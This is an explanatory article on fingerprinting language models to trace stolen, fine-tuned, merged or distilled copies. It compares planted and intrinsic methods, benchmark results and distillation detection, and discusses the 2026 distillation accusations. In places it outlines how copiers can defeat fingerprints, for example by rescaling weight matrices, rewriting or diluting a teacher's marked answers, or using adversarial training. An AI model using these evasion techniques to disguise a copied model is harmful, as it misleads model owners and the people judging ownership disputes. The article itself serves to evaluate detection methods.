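The inputs are hard to recognise as a test because they read at least as naturally as ordinary user requests. But the tester needs the probability of every token, which many APIs don't provide. The articles in the experiments came from public collections, so an independent developer could have trained on the same ones. An owner would need private texts to rule this out. One collection barely affected the model's abilities, while another noticeably reduced them.

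### Sentence structure

A fingerprint can also be a general pattern in a model's word choice. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) use a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "red" and "green" tokens, then train the model to use green tokens more often, but only when it writes about a chosen subject. The tester joins the answers to many questions and checks whether green tokens are unusually common.

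PROSE, from *The Shape of Ownership* by Sun, Chen and colleagues (September 2026), plants sentence structures instead. For mathematics, Sun and colleagues chose four ways of stating a conclusion. "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added" have different word orders but the same structure. They describe such structures in abstract meaning representation, a notation that records how the parts of a sentence relate to each other and ignores the exact wording.

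To make the training data, they had a DeepSeek model solve maths problems and end each solution with one of the four structures. A program discarded the solutions that didn't fit. They then fine-tuned the model they wanted to protect on 500 of these solutions and 500 ordinary instructions, so that it would use the structures only for maths.

To test a suspect, the owner asks 100 new maths questions and counts the answers that end with one of the structures. The threshold is

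τ = Mp₀ + √((M/2) ln(1/α)), rounded up,

where M is the number of questions, p₀ the highest plausible rate at which an unrelated model uses the structures, and α the acceptable false positive rate. None of 100 answers from each of three ordinary models had the structures, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.95%. With α = 0.001, the threshold is 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.5, or 22 after rounding up.

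The unmodified fingerprinted models scored 96 to 100. Sun and colleagues then tested each of three models under 19 changes, such as new system prompts, quantisation and translating the answers into French and back. PROSE still detected the fingerprint in all 57 cases. In the same tests, Chain & Hash succeeded 56 times, the red-green method 50, Instructional Fingerprinting 40 and Perinucleus sampling 29. PROSE was also the only one of these methods to detect a model trained on the fingerprinted model's answers.

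The evidence that PROSE avoids false matches is weaker. It flagged none of the three ordinary models, but with so few tested, the underlying false positive rate could be as high as 63%. The calculated rate of 0.1% applies only if other models use the structures as rarely as these three did. The structures are normal English, so another developer's model might favour one of them.

Sun and colleagues found no overall loss of ability. One model's maths score rose from 56% to 65%, possibly because it learned from a stronger model's solutions. They used only 100 questions per benchmark, so they could have missed a loss of a few points.

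### How the methods compare

No method is best in every respect:

| Method | Test questions | Number of uses | Harm to the model | Protection against forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Conspicuous jumbles | Few, because all ten share an answer | Small with either remedy, but 4 to 15 points in iSeal's tests | Trusted third party |
| Chain & Hash | Natural questions or random tokens | Ten questions in most tests | Mostly under 2%, up to 6% on maths | Hash, preferably with an early commitment |
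| Perinucleus sampling | Natural questions | Thousands | From almost none to about 5% | Optional hash |
| iSeal | Coded strings | A new text for each test | 1 to 9 points | Secret key, registration authority and judge |
| EverTracer | News articles | 100 articles | Depends on the articles | None built in |
| PROSE | New questions on one subject | Many, until someone works out the structures | None found in small tests | None built in |

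Making a fingerprint harder to notice also weakens the evidence it provides. If a model responds to a jumble of Chinese characters with the word "hedgehog", the response is almost impossible to explain by chance, but the query is easy to spot and block. A maths question with a normal answer attracts no attention, but the owner needs many answers and a good estimate of how other models would reply.

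How many times a fingerprint can be used also depends on what each test reveals. With fixed pairs, a test exposes only the questions asked, so the rest remain usable. With PROSE, the owner never has to repeat a question, but all the answers share the same four structures. A thief who worked them out could rewrite every conclusion and disable the fingerprint. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the fingerprint against a thief who learns the structures.

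An owner who uses EverTracer or PROSE can partly protect against forgery by publishing a hash of the planted articles or sentence structures before releasing the model. Without a published hash, an accuser could look for texts that someone else's model has already memorised, or sentence structures it already uses often, and claim to have planted them.

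## What survives fine-tuning, quantisation and merging

Chain & Hash fingerprints usually survived fine-tuning in their inventors' tests but not in later ones. Both results could be right, because "fine-tuning" can mean a few minutes of training on a few thousand examples or months of training on billions of words. Describing a fingerprint as robust is therefore not very informative unless the description includes the kind of change, its size and the error rate of the test.

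### Making robustness exact

Let c be a kind of change, such as fine-tuning, and d its dose, such as the number of training examples. The tester first sets a threshold τ that only 1% of independent models exceed. The robustness of the fingerprint is then

R(c, d) = P(score of the source model after change c at dose d > τ).

A full result also includes how much the change degrades the model, since removing the fingerprint by pruning doesn't help a copier if the model then writes nonsense. In the pruning tests of *CTCC* (2025), which proposes a planted fingerprint, the models became steadily worse at predicting text as more weights were removed.

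Most tests modify the model only lightly. *CTCC* fine-tunes on three datasets, of 6,000, 15,000 and 52,000 instructions, for at most two passes each. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) fine-tunes on 6,000 examples for three passes, rounds the weights to 8 and 4 bits, and merges the fingerprinted model with another given a fifth or two fifths as much weight. By contrast, Llemma, a maths model derived from Llama 2 through Code Llama, had hundreds of billions of tokens of further training.

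### Why answers change more than weights

The ten descendants of LLaMA-7B that HuRef's inventors examined had cosine similarities to it of at least 0.996. If a change is at right angles to the original weights and r times as long, the similarity is

cos = 1 / √(1 + r²),

so 0.996 means that training moved the weights by about 9% of their length.

A model's answers can change much more than its weights because training shifts many weights in a coordinated way. Suppose a unit has 4,096 inputs that are each 1 or −1, multiplies each by a weight that is also 1 or −1, and adds up the results. If the signs are random, the sum typically has a magnitude of about √4,096 = 64. If training then shifts every weight by 0.02 in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by 4,096 × 0.02 ≈ 82. That is more than its original size, yet the old and new weights have a similarity of 0.9998. Real training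 has to suit many inputs at once, so the effect is weaker but works the same way.

Quantisation also changes nearly every weight, but the rounding errors vary in sign and partly cancel. If rounding moved each weight in the example up or down by 0.1 at random, the sum would typically change by only 0.1 × 64 = 6.4. A quantised copy can therefore answer more like the source than a fine-tuned copy does, even when its weights differ more from the source's.

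*TokenPrint* (2026) shows how far outputs can drift by comparing the tokens that 32 public models predict. Models fine-tuned from the same base had an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.48 for models trained independently on identical data and 0.22 for models with no known connection. After a correction for differences in vocabulary, the average was 0.33 for models with the same base and 0.35 for those trained on identical data. On this measure, sharing training data made models at least as similar as sharing a base model did.

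Merging has a different effect. Most merges combine models that have the same base. If the base has weights B and the two fine-tuned versions are B + Δ₁ and B + Δ₂, a merge that gives the first a share a is

a(B + Δ₁) + (1 − a)(B + Δ₂) = B + aΔ₁ + (1 − a)Δ₂.

Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base preserves the base weights in full, so comparing weights still reveals the base. If each fine-tuning change has a norm 9% that of the base weights and the two changes are unrelated, the average is only about 6.4% away from the base, closer than either parent. But averaging halves the weight changes found in only one parent, including those that encode any fingerprint its owner planted.

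Experiments have produced different results on how well planted fingerprints survive merging. In *KinGuard* (2026), merging a fingerprinted Llama 2-7B with the maths model WizardMath-7B quickly erased both Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash, while the paper's own fingerprint stayed close to 100%. *DNF* (2026) found Instructional Fingerprinting much more robust to merging on Mistral, and attributes this to the method's use of rare tokens, which have little to do with the model's normal behaviour.

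The two papers also disagree about fine-tuning. *KinGuard* found Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable after two passes through up to 52,000 examples, but in *DNF* all its answers survived two rounds on 5,000 examples each. The smaller number of examples in *DNF* may explain part of the difference. Both papers found that fine-tuning completely erased Chain & Hash (apparently the method *DNF* calls HashChain). These results, like those of Xu, Han and Xing, conflict with the inventors' own.

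### LeaFBench

Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench to make fingerprinting methods easier to compare by running them all on the same models. They released it in August 2025 and last revised the paper that November.

The benchmark starts from seven base models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Llama 2-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and TinyLlama. Shao and colleagues collected 65 sets of weights in these families from Hugging Face, including instruction-tuned versions and 52 other derivatives, such as a tarot reader made from TinyLlama. They also ran each of the seven instruction-tuned models in 12 other ways: with six system prompts, three sampling settings, document retrieval and two simple kinds of interference with the queries or outputs. This gives 149 instances in 13 categories. The benchmark compares each of 13 source models (six base and seven instruction-tuned)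 with all 149 instances, for a total of 1,937 pairs.

Two of the eight methods are new here. "Gradient" compares statistics of the adjustments that further training would make to each model's weights. SEF, a simple baseline, turns each model's answers into lists of numbers and compares the averages.

| Method | What it uses | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the weights (Yoon and colleagues) | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
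| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Internal activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | Gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Answers | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| Test by Gao and colleagues | Answers | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Answers | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| SEF | Answers | 0.581 | 28.2% |

REEF misses more than a third of the related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, despite an AUC of almost 0.9. Overall accuracy is even less informative than AUC, because only 279 of the 1,937 pairs are matches if all models in a family count as related. A test that never reported a match would be right 86% of the time, more often than TRAP (82%) or LLMmap (84%).

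REEF probably does worse than the weight-based methods because independent networks learn similar internal representations. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* applied it to the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. Related pairs had an average similarity of 0.843 and unrelated pairs 0.718, with considerable overlap. Even after a correction for small-sample bias, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was more similar to the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). The networks' shared design explains only part of the similarity between unrelated models. With the same correction, the seven base models had an average similarity of 0.69 to each other, but only 0.46 with random weights.

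The results for each kind of modified weights show where the methods fail. These are AUCs:

| Method | Full fine-tuning | Small adapters | Quantisation | Merging | "Distillation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the weights | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HuRef | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| REEF | 0.843 | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.936 | 0.843 |
| Gradient | 0.731 | 0.772 | 0.749 | 0.818 | 0.886 |
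| TRAP | 0.619 | 0.661 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.567 |
| Test by Gao and colleagues | 0.505 | 0.509 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| LLMmap | 0.535 | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| SEF | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.534 | 0.578 | 0.516 |

Some of the "distilled" models in LeaFBench are ordinary fine-tuned versions of the source model. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training Qwen2.5-14B on answers from its R1 model, and LeaFBench treats Qwen2.5-14B as the source.

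Weight-based methods rarely miss a copy, though full fine-tuning is the hardest change for them. Counting each set of weights once, there are 123 related pairs. The published rates correspond to 116 pairs detected by HuRef and 122 by the method that compares the spread of the weights. HuRef's seven misses appear to be six fine-tuned models and one merge. The spread method's only miss seems to be a fine-tuned TinyLlama, which may have had unusually heavy training or may be wrongly described on Hugging Face. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing descent and merges from samples of the weights, guards against wrong descriptions by citing the publisher's documentation for every pair of models it labels.

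Zeng and colleagues report that AWM made no errors on a different collection, which included 60 pairs of related models covering six kinds of further training and modification.

LeaFBench groups modifications by type but doesn't measure how much each one changes the model, so it can't show how much change a method can withstand. Its "fine-tuning" category includes both a spellchecker for a food database and Alibaba's own maths version of Qwen2.5. The false positive rates also depend on few independent cases, because seven model families form only 21 pairs. Even if a method never confused two of these families, it could still confuse up to 13% of new pairs.

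### What the black-box methods detect

Most of LeaFBench's instances are unmodified models. The seven instruction-tuned models and their 84 alternative set-ups share seven sets of weights. A test that recognised only unchanged weights would therefore match each instruction-tuned source with 13 instances and each base source with itself, for a total of 97 of the 279 related pairs, or 35%. The test by Gao and colleagues detected 35.6% of those pairs, and the other black-box methods detected fewer.

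The overall rates don't show which pairs a method detected, but the benchmark's partial AUC gives some evidence. It covers only thresholds with a false positive rate of at most 5%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmark has 13 related pairs in which the suspect is an instruction-tuned model with no further changes. The source is the same model in seven of them and the suspect's base model in the other six. A method that detected all seven identical pairs and none of the other six would score 0.763, which is exactly what LLMmap, SEF and the test by Gao and colleagues scored. On fully fine-tuned models and models with adapters, they scored between 0.502 and 0.536, close to chance.

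At low false positive rates, these three methods thus seem to test whether two models are the same, not whether one was derived from the other. LLMmap and the test by Gao and colleagues were designed to test identity, so their low scores show that they are unsuitable for finding modified copies, not that they fail at their intended task.

System prompts made little difference to some of the methods. The test by Gao and colleagues still had a partial AUC of 0.763 when the model had instructions to play a role or reason step by step. Document retrieval did more damage, probably because the inserted documents change what the answers are about:

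| Method | Partial AUC, no additions | With role-playing prompts | With document retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test by Gao and colleagues | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.696 |
| LLMmap | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.618 |
| SEF | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.570 |
| TRAP | 0.701 | 0.699 | 0.595 |

Black-box methods did much worse when the source was a base model. Across the six model families with both base and instruction-tuned versions, TRAP's average AUC was 0.84 for instruction-tuned sources and 0.59 for base ones, while LLMmap's averages were 0.74 and 0.51. Shao and colleagues suggest that base models are harder to recognise because their answers are more random. The benchmark's make-up may also explain the gap, because 13 of an instruction-tuned source's 19 to 25 related instances share its exact weights, while no other instance shares a base source's weights. The tests with base sources are therefore closer to what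 an owner faces when someone has modified a stolen model.

### Newer methods on the same models

Some of the same researchers later used LeaFBench to test ZeroPrint, which measures how a model's answers change when the prompt changes slightly. Shao and colleagues report that ZeroPrint detected 36.6% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, about as many as the test by Gao and colleagues.

In November 2026, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, improved on this with a similar idea. They take four unfinished pieces of code and make four variants of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. Each model answers every version ten times, which makes 200 answers. An existing language model turns the answers into lists of numbers, and the tester calculates the direction in which each of the K = 16 variants moves the average answer. If rᵢ is that direction for the source and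 r′ᵢ for the suspect, the score is

s = (1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · (r′ᵢ − r̄′),

where r̄ and r̄′ are each model's average over all the variants. Subtracting the averages removes any effect that typing errors have in general. For example, if errors tend to make both models write shorter code, that says nothing about descent.

SetPrint had an AUC of 0.776 and detected 40.3% of related pairs. Without subtracting the averages, it detected 33.3%. When Han and colleagues matched the source's changes with the suspect's in random order, the AUC fell to 0.494, so the method depends on both models reacting alike to the same errors. In the same comparison, LLM DNA used a classifier trained on labelled examples and had a higher AUC, 0.806. But it detected only 29.2% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, so an accuser would do better with SetPrint.

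Even 40.3% is only slightly more than the 35% that recognising unchanged weights alone would give. The best black-box results come from other collections of models, which each method's developers chose themselves. *DuFFin* (2026) reports a score above 0.99 on variants of four base models. Stemma, which uses exam questions that the source model gets wrong, detected 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

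Stemma's advantage probably doesn't come from easier test models. Zhang and colleagues also ran two methods that have LeaFBench scores. LLMmap's AUC was 0.665 on the Stemma test models and 0.632 on LeaFBench, while ZeroPrint's was 0.617 on the Stemma test models and 0.720 on LeaFBench. At a 1% false positive rate, both methods detected far fewer related pairs on the Stemma test models than on LeaFBench. A LeaFBench score for Stemma would still be useful, because Zhang and colleagues chose the test models and set up the competing methods.

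### Incidental and deliberate change

Nearly all of these experiments measure robustness to incidental change. Somebody fine-tuned a model for a new task or quantised it to save memory, and any damage to the fingerprint was a side effect. A thief who fears discovery has a reason to damage it on purpose. The relevant figure for incidental change is an average of R(c, d) over the changes people usually make, but for deliberate change it is the lowest R(c, d) among all the changes that leave the model useful. That minimum can be very low even when the average is high.

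HuRef detected 94.3% of related pairs on LeaFBench, the second-best result, but it failed to recognise a copy that Zhu and colleagues had disguised without changing the model's output. The best-performing method compares the spread of the weights, which a copier can alter by rescaling pairs of matrices.

Developers of black-box methods usually don't test against such opponents. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, assume the provider knows how Stemma works in general but not which questions it will ask. LeaFBench's two simple kinds of interference hardly affected most black-box scores, but neither was designed to defeat a particular method. Shao and colleagues cite September 2025 work by Nasery, Contente and others, which showed that a determined adversary could defeat several fingerprinting schemes that withstand ordinary changes, with little loss to the model's usefulness.

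## Whether a distilled model carries its teacher's fingerprint

Someone who copies a model through its API can escape most tests that detect modified copies. A distilled model that starts from other weights shares none with its teacher, so the only possible evidence is behaviour it learned from the teacher's outputs. It may have learned little beyond correct answers, which any good model would give.

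Some fingerprints do carry over to distilled models. Conferrable examples are inputs chosen because students of an image classifier inherit its mistakes on them. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model with their multiple-choice method. They trained a Llama 2 model on a Mistral model's ordinary answers, and the share of fingerprint prompts on which it picked the owner's option rose from 31% to 88%. TRAP's score stayed at 0.50, and ZeroPrint's fell from 0.56 to 0.25. The comparison covered only one student and included no Llama 2 model trained on a different teacher's answers, so it is unclear how much of the increase is specific to Mistral.

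### What "distilled" means in published tests

"Distilled" can describe a network trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs, another developer's model fine-tuned on them, or a copy of the teacher trained further. The copy starts from the teacher's weights, so a descent test is enough to recognise it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which LeaFBench includes, is another developer's model fine-tuned on R1's answers, so comparing weights reveals its descent from Qwen2.5-14B but not its link to R1.

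Experiments on image classifiers usually test for imitation by training a new network, often a smaller one. The language-model experiments described below test for it by fine-tuning an existing model whose weights differ from the teacher's, which takes much less compute than training from scratch.

### Dataset inference

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, look for traces of the owner's training data instead of traces of the model. They argue that every copy contains some information from that data, whatever method the copier used. Classifiers tend to place their training images further from the decision boundary than new images, and a student may inherit some of this difference.

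A simplified model shows why margins are larger on training examples than on new ones. Suppose each example consists of a useful signal and D values of pure noise with variance σ², and a linear classifier learns by adding up its training examples, each multiplied by its label (1 or −1). The weights then include each training example's noise, which raises that example's margin by Dσ² on average, while the noise in a new example adds nothing on average. The difference is too small to detect reliably from one example, but it can be seen in the average of several.

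For a real network behind an API, the tester estimates the distance to the boundary by adding random noise to an image, step by step in one direction, until the label changes. Thirty such walks give 30 distances per image. A small network, which the owner has trained on the source model's distances, turns them into a score that is lower for images that look familiar. The tester does this for k of the owner's private training images and k public images, and compares the average scores with a t-test:

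t = (c̄_public − c̄_private) / √((s²_public + s²_private) / k),

where c̄ is an average score and s a standard deviation. If k is 10, the averages differ by 1.0 and both standard deviations are 0.8, then t is 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.006.

Maini and colleagues obtained these approximate p-values with ten private images and black-box access:

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
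| The source model itself | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Distilled with the owner's training images | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Trained on the source's probabilities for other images | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| Trained on the source's labels for other images | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| Independent model | 0.675 | 1 |

The test is weakest on CIFAR-100 copies made by querying the source with other images, which is how an outsider would distil a model. Using more private images strengthens the test, but 100 images take up to 30,000 queries, and each image reveals part of the owner's data.

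The independent model in this experiment was an easy case. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that it was trained on the same public images that the test used for comparison, which made the test less likely to flag it as stolen. For a fairer test, they split the CIFAR-10 training images in half and trained the owner's model on one half and an independent model on the other. With ten private images, the test wrongly flagged the independent model with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. On CIFAR-100 the p-value was about 0.01. Using more private images made the false match stronger, and neither a larger scoring network nor more data to train it solved the problem.

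They also proved that false matches can occur in the simplified linear model. When the signal is weak and the noise strong, the probability of wrongly flagging an independent model is greater than

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m))),

where m is the number of training examples and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 10 and m = 50,000, this is 49% for ten private examples and still 31% for 10,000. For deeper networks, they used a known bound on how well classifiers generalise to argue that two models trained on similar data have similar margins, however many examples the owner reveals.

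A copier can also avoid detection through adversarial training. When Szyller and colleagues used it to train a network on the owner's own CIFAR-10 images, the p-value was 0.15, so the test missed the network. Accuracy fell from 92% to 86%.

Later researchers adapted dataset inference to language models, and *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) aims to remove the need for comparison data that the model was not trained on. But language models are trained largely on public text, so even a perfect test of whether a model was trained on particular text would often flag developers who had used the same websites.

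### Recognising the teacher's sentence patterns

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's writing. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five larger ones: Google's Gemma 2, two Llama 3 models and two models from Mistral. The tasks included summarising articles, answering questions and following instructions.

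Two obvious approaches to identifying a student's teacher failed. A student's text was not reliably more similar to its own teacher's text than to other models', and teachers did not reliably assign the highest probability to their own students' text. Gemma, for instance, assigned low probabilities to summaries written by one of its own students.

Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues labelled each word with its part of speech and recorded which of the 50 most common four-word patterns, such as determiner–adjective–noun–verb, appeared in a text. A simple classifier trained on the teachers' patterns then predicted the teacher from the student's text. It was right 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for random guessing and 44% to 68% for a classifier based on the words themselves. The method always picks one of the five candidates, so it would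 also assign a teacher to a model that had none.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get much better results by using a second model for comparison. They take an earlier version of the suspect, from before the suspected distillation, and measure which candidate teacher's text has become more probable since. For a text y the score is

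f(y) = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y),

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, R is the earlier version and S the suspect. Suppose teacher A's text scores 1.20 under R and 0.90 under S, while teacher B's scores 0.70 and 0.65. The suspect finds B's text more probable, perhaps because B writes simply. But A's text has improved by 0.30 and B's by only 0.05, so A is the more likely teacher.

Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, each on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers. Given four candidate teachers, the method identified the right one for all 19 students they kept. It never identified Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher when it had only the student's probabilities and not those of the student before fine-tuning. In one experiment, the method identified each of the three teachers from students trained on just 32 examples. It also picked DeepSeek-R1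 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models known to have learned from it.

Deciding whether a model had any of the candidates as its teacher is harder. The tester measures the best candidate's lead over the second best and compares it with a threshold set on other students. When the threshold came from students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students, and it made no false accusations when the researchers removed the true teacher from the list. When the threshold came only from students of other teachers, the test accused the wrong model in 5 of 19 cases. It also detected just one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, the only teacher that doesn't write out its reasoning.

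This dependence on reasoning is a serious limitation for commercial models, which often show only a summary of it. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. The tester also needs the suspect's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the model. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, has no close predecessor with public weights, so the researchers compared it with GPT-2 XL from 2019. The method then ranked DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview as the most likely teachers. Rawat and colleagues consider this result highly uncertain, partly because those two models may have learned from OpenAI's o1.

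### Training on watermarked text

An owner can get stronger evidence by marking the teacher's outputs in advance. At each step, the usual text watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to pick a new random set of "green" tokens, which it then favours. A student trained on the text learns a faint preference for the same tokens.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, worked out how to detect this preference. The student's ordinary output contains too little of it, so they feed the student watermarked text from the teacher and check which token it predicts at each position. They count each combination of context and token only once, because repetitions would make chance agreement look significant. If the student never trained on watermarked text, the number of green tokens among N predictions follows a binomial distribution with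 probability γ, the green share of the vocabulary.

With γ = 25% and a million predictions, chance typically moves the green share by 0.04 percentage points. A share of 25.2% would therefore have a p-value of about two in a million, even though nobody would notice the difference in the student's writing.

In the experiment, a Llama-7B student was trained on 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, 5% of which came from a watermarked Llama 2 model. With access to the student's token probabilities, a test for traces of the watermark gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵. The student's average benchmark score was almost the same with the watermarked data (15.9) as without it (15.8).

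Because the key is secret and random, an independent model should not favour the green tokens, even if its developer used very similar data. This avoids the problem that Szyller and colleagues found in dataset inference. But a match shows only that the student learned from the teacher's text, which the student's developer could have found on a website or in a public dataset.

### Fingerprints designed to survive distillation

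An ordinary watermark favours all green tokens equally, including ones that a student is unlikely to learn. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and favour the tokens that would teach it the most. If the stand-in gives token t the probability qₜ, and all green tokens together have the probability L, the adjustment is

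Δₜ = qₜ(1 − L) for a green token and −qₜL for a red one.

If two green tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 and the rest are red, L is 0.6. The first token's adjustment is then 0.20 and the second's is only 0.04, whereas an ordinary watermark would raise both by the same amount. The teacher adds a multiple of the adjustment, Δₜ, to each token's log-probability before picking a token.

To test a suspect, the owner measures its green share g over n different contexts. The p-value is at most

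exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

With γ = 0.5 and g = 0.51, this is 0.14 for 10,000 contexts and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for 100,000.

In the hardest test, the students returned only text, had a different design from the stand-in and had trained on answers the owner didn't use in the test. Xu, Robey and colleagues chose the loosest threshold that flagged none of 100 students trained on unmarked answers. At that threshold, their method detected 55% of the students trained on marked answers, compared with 24% for an ordinary watermark. The true false positive rate could still be up to 3%, because they tested only 100 unmarked students.

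At this strength, the fingerprint reduced the teacher's score on a set of school maths problems to 67%, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting. Xu, Robey and colleagues suggest that companies could mark only their answers to suspected distillers. The student may then learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, which weakens the evidence.

*Watermark Basins* (October 2026) describes how training on watermarked text moves a student's weights slightly in a direction that depends on the teacher's key. Its method, WM-Basin, tests for this shift through an API instead of counting green tokens. In tests with six families of students, four teachers and four kinds of watermark, it did much better than existing methods, and it still worked after quantisation, pruning and reinforcement learning. A copier can hide the signal from a tester who has only API access by training the student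 further on unmarked text or by rewriting the teacher's answers before using them, but a tester who has the student's weights can still find it.

Like PROSE, which also detected a student, these methods have to be in place before the copier collects the answers, so they can't help with text a company has already sent out unmarked.

### A model that gives another model's name

People often suspect distillation when a chatbot says it is another developer's model, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often did in Tian's tests. This is weak evidence, because the web has many conversations in which ChatGPT gives its name, and a developer who trains on web pages will collect some of them without querying OpenAI's models. Sander and colleagues mention that workers hired to write training examples sometimes have ChatGPT write them, so a developer can also train on its output by accident.

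A model that outputs its own name may still have been distilled from a rival's. Its developer can remove from the training data every answer that contains the rival's name, or add examples with the correct name.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a company has to link many accounts to detect a campaign. Rawat and colleagues note that the companies detect campaigns mainly from records of requests and internet addresses, not by testing the suspected student model.

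In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese companies distilling American models. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. It also links particular teachers to particular students, for instance Claude Fable 5 to Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The advisory's summary supports the accusation by citing how much text the companies got and the routes they used, which include cloud providers, resellers that hide customers' details, premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers, and proxy services known as "transfer stations". It mentions no fingerprint tests on the companies' models. Records of accounts and traffic can show that somebody collected a model's answers, but not that a particular model learned from them.

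One of the advisory's lists also has inconsistent dates. It is supposed to cover the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but it includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain some of the entries, but not Sonnet 4.5, because it came out after the stated period.

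Rawat and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 itself. Their method ranked o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview near the top of the possible teachers. R1 also tended to use unusual characters, as o1 does, and by their measure this signal was more than ten times as strong as in students they had trained on o1's answers. The difference may be partly due to the comparison model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is much older and smaller than R1. Rawat and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

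Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and the agencies acknowledge that it is a legitimate research technique. They object to the scale of the campaigns, which they call the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and to the unauthorised access, which breaks the American companies' terms of use.

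## False accusations and the strength of a match as evidence

An owner who finds a match still has to show several other things before it supports an accusation of theft. The full argument has five premises:

1. The suspect matches the source model.
2. An independent model would be very unlikely to match.
3. The accuser fixed the fingerprint before examining the suspect.
4. The suspect came from the source, and not the source from the suspect or both from a third model.
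5. The suspect's developer had no right to use the source in this way.

### Repeating the test, direction and permission

Someone other than the accuser can easily check that two models match by repeating the test. The models' saved answers are weak evidence, because the accuser could have edited them. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a judge runs the fingerprint inputs on both models. The judge needs only API access to the suspect model, and its operator doesn't have to know about the test.

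A match usually doesn't show which model came first. Cosine similarity and CKA give the same score if you swap the two models, so the maker of a fine-tuned copy could use them to accuse the original developer. The test for the order of the training data can show which came first, because an ancestor can't contain traces of later training. Evaluations often ignore direction too. When Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma, they counted all 98 pairs from the same family as matches, whichever model came first.

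A thief can plant a second fingerprint in a stolen model, so both the owner and the thief may have one that works. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes asking each party for the original model without any fingerprint and for a version that carries only their own. A thief who started from the fingerprinted model can't supply either, because every version the thief makes still contains the owner's fingerprint.

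Owners who rely on an intrinsic fingerprint need dates and records instead. They could, for example, save versions of the model throughout training, along with the data used between them, so that a judge can repeat the training. Liu and colleagues object that this helps only if the suspect model is an exact copy, and that other researchers have forged such records for less than the training cost.

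A fingerprint cannot show that a use was unauthorised. That has to be established from contracts, licences and account records, because many developers publish weights under licences that allow modified versions, and a company may have obtained a model through a partner.

### When copies are rare

Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, one of which is a copy. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test flags about ten of the 999 independent models. Even if it also flags the copy, most of the flagged models are innocent. The chance that a flagged model is the copy is

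P(copy | flagged) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of copies among the suspects, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate.

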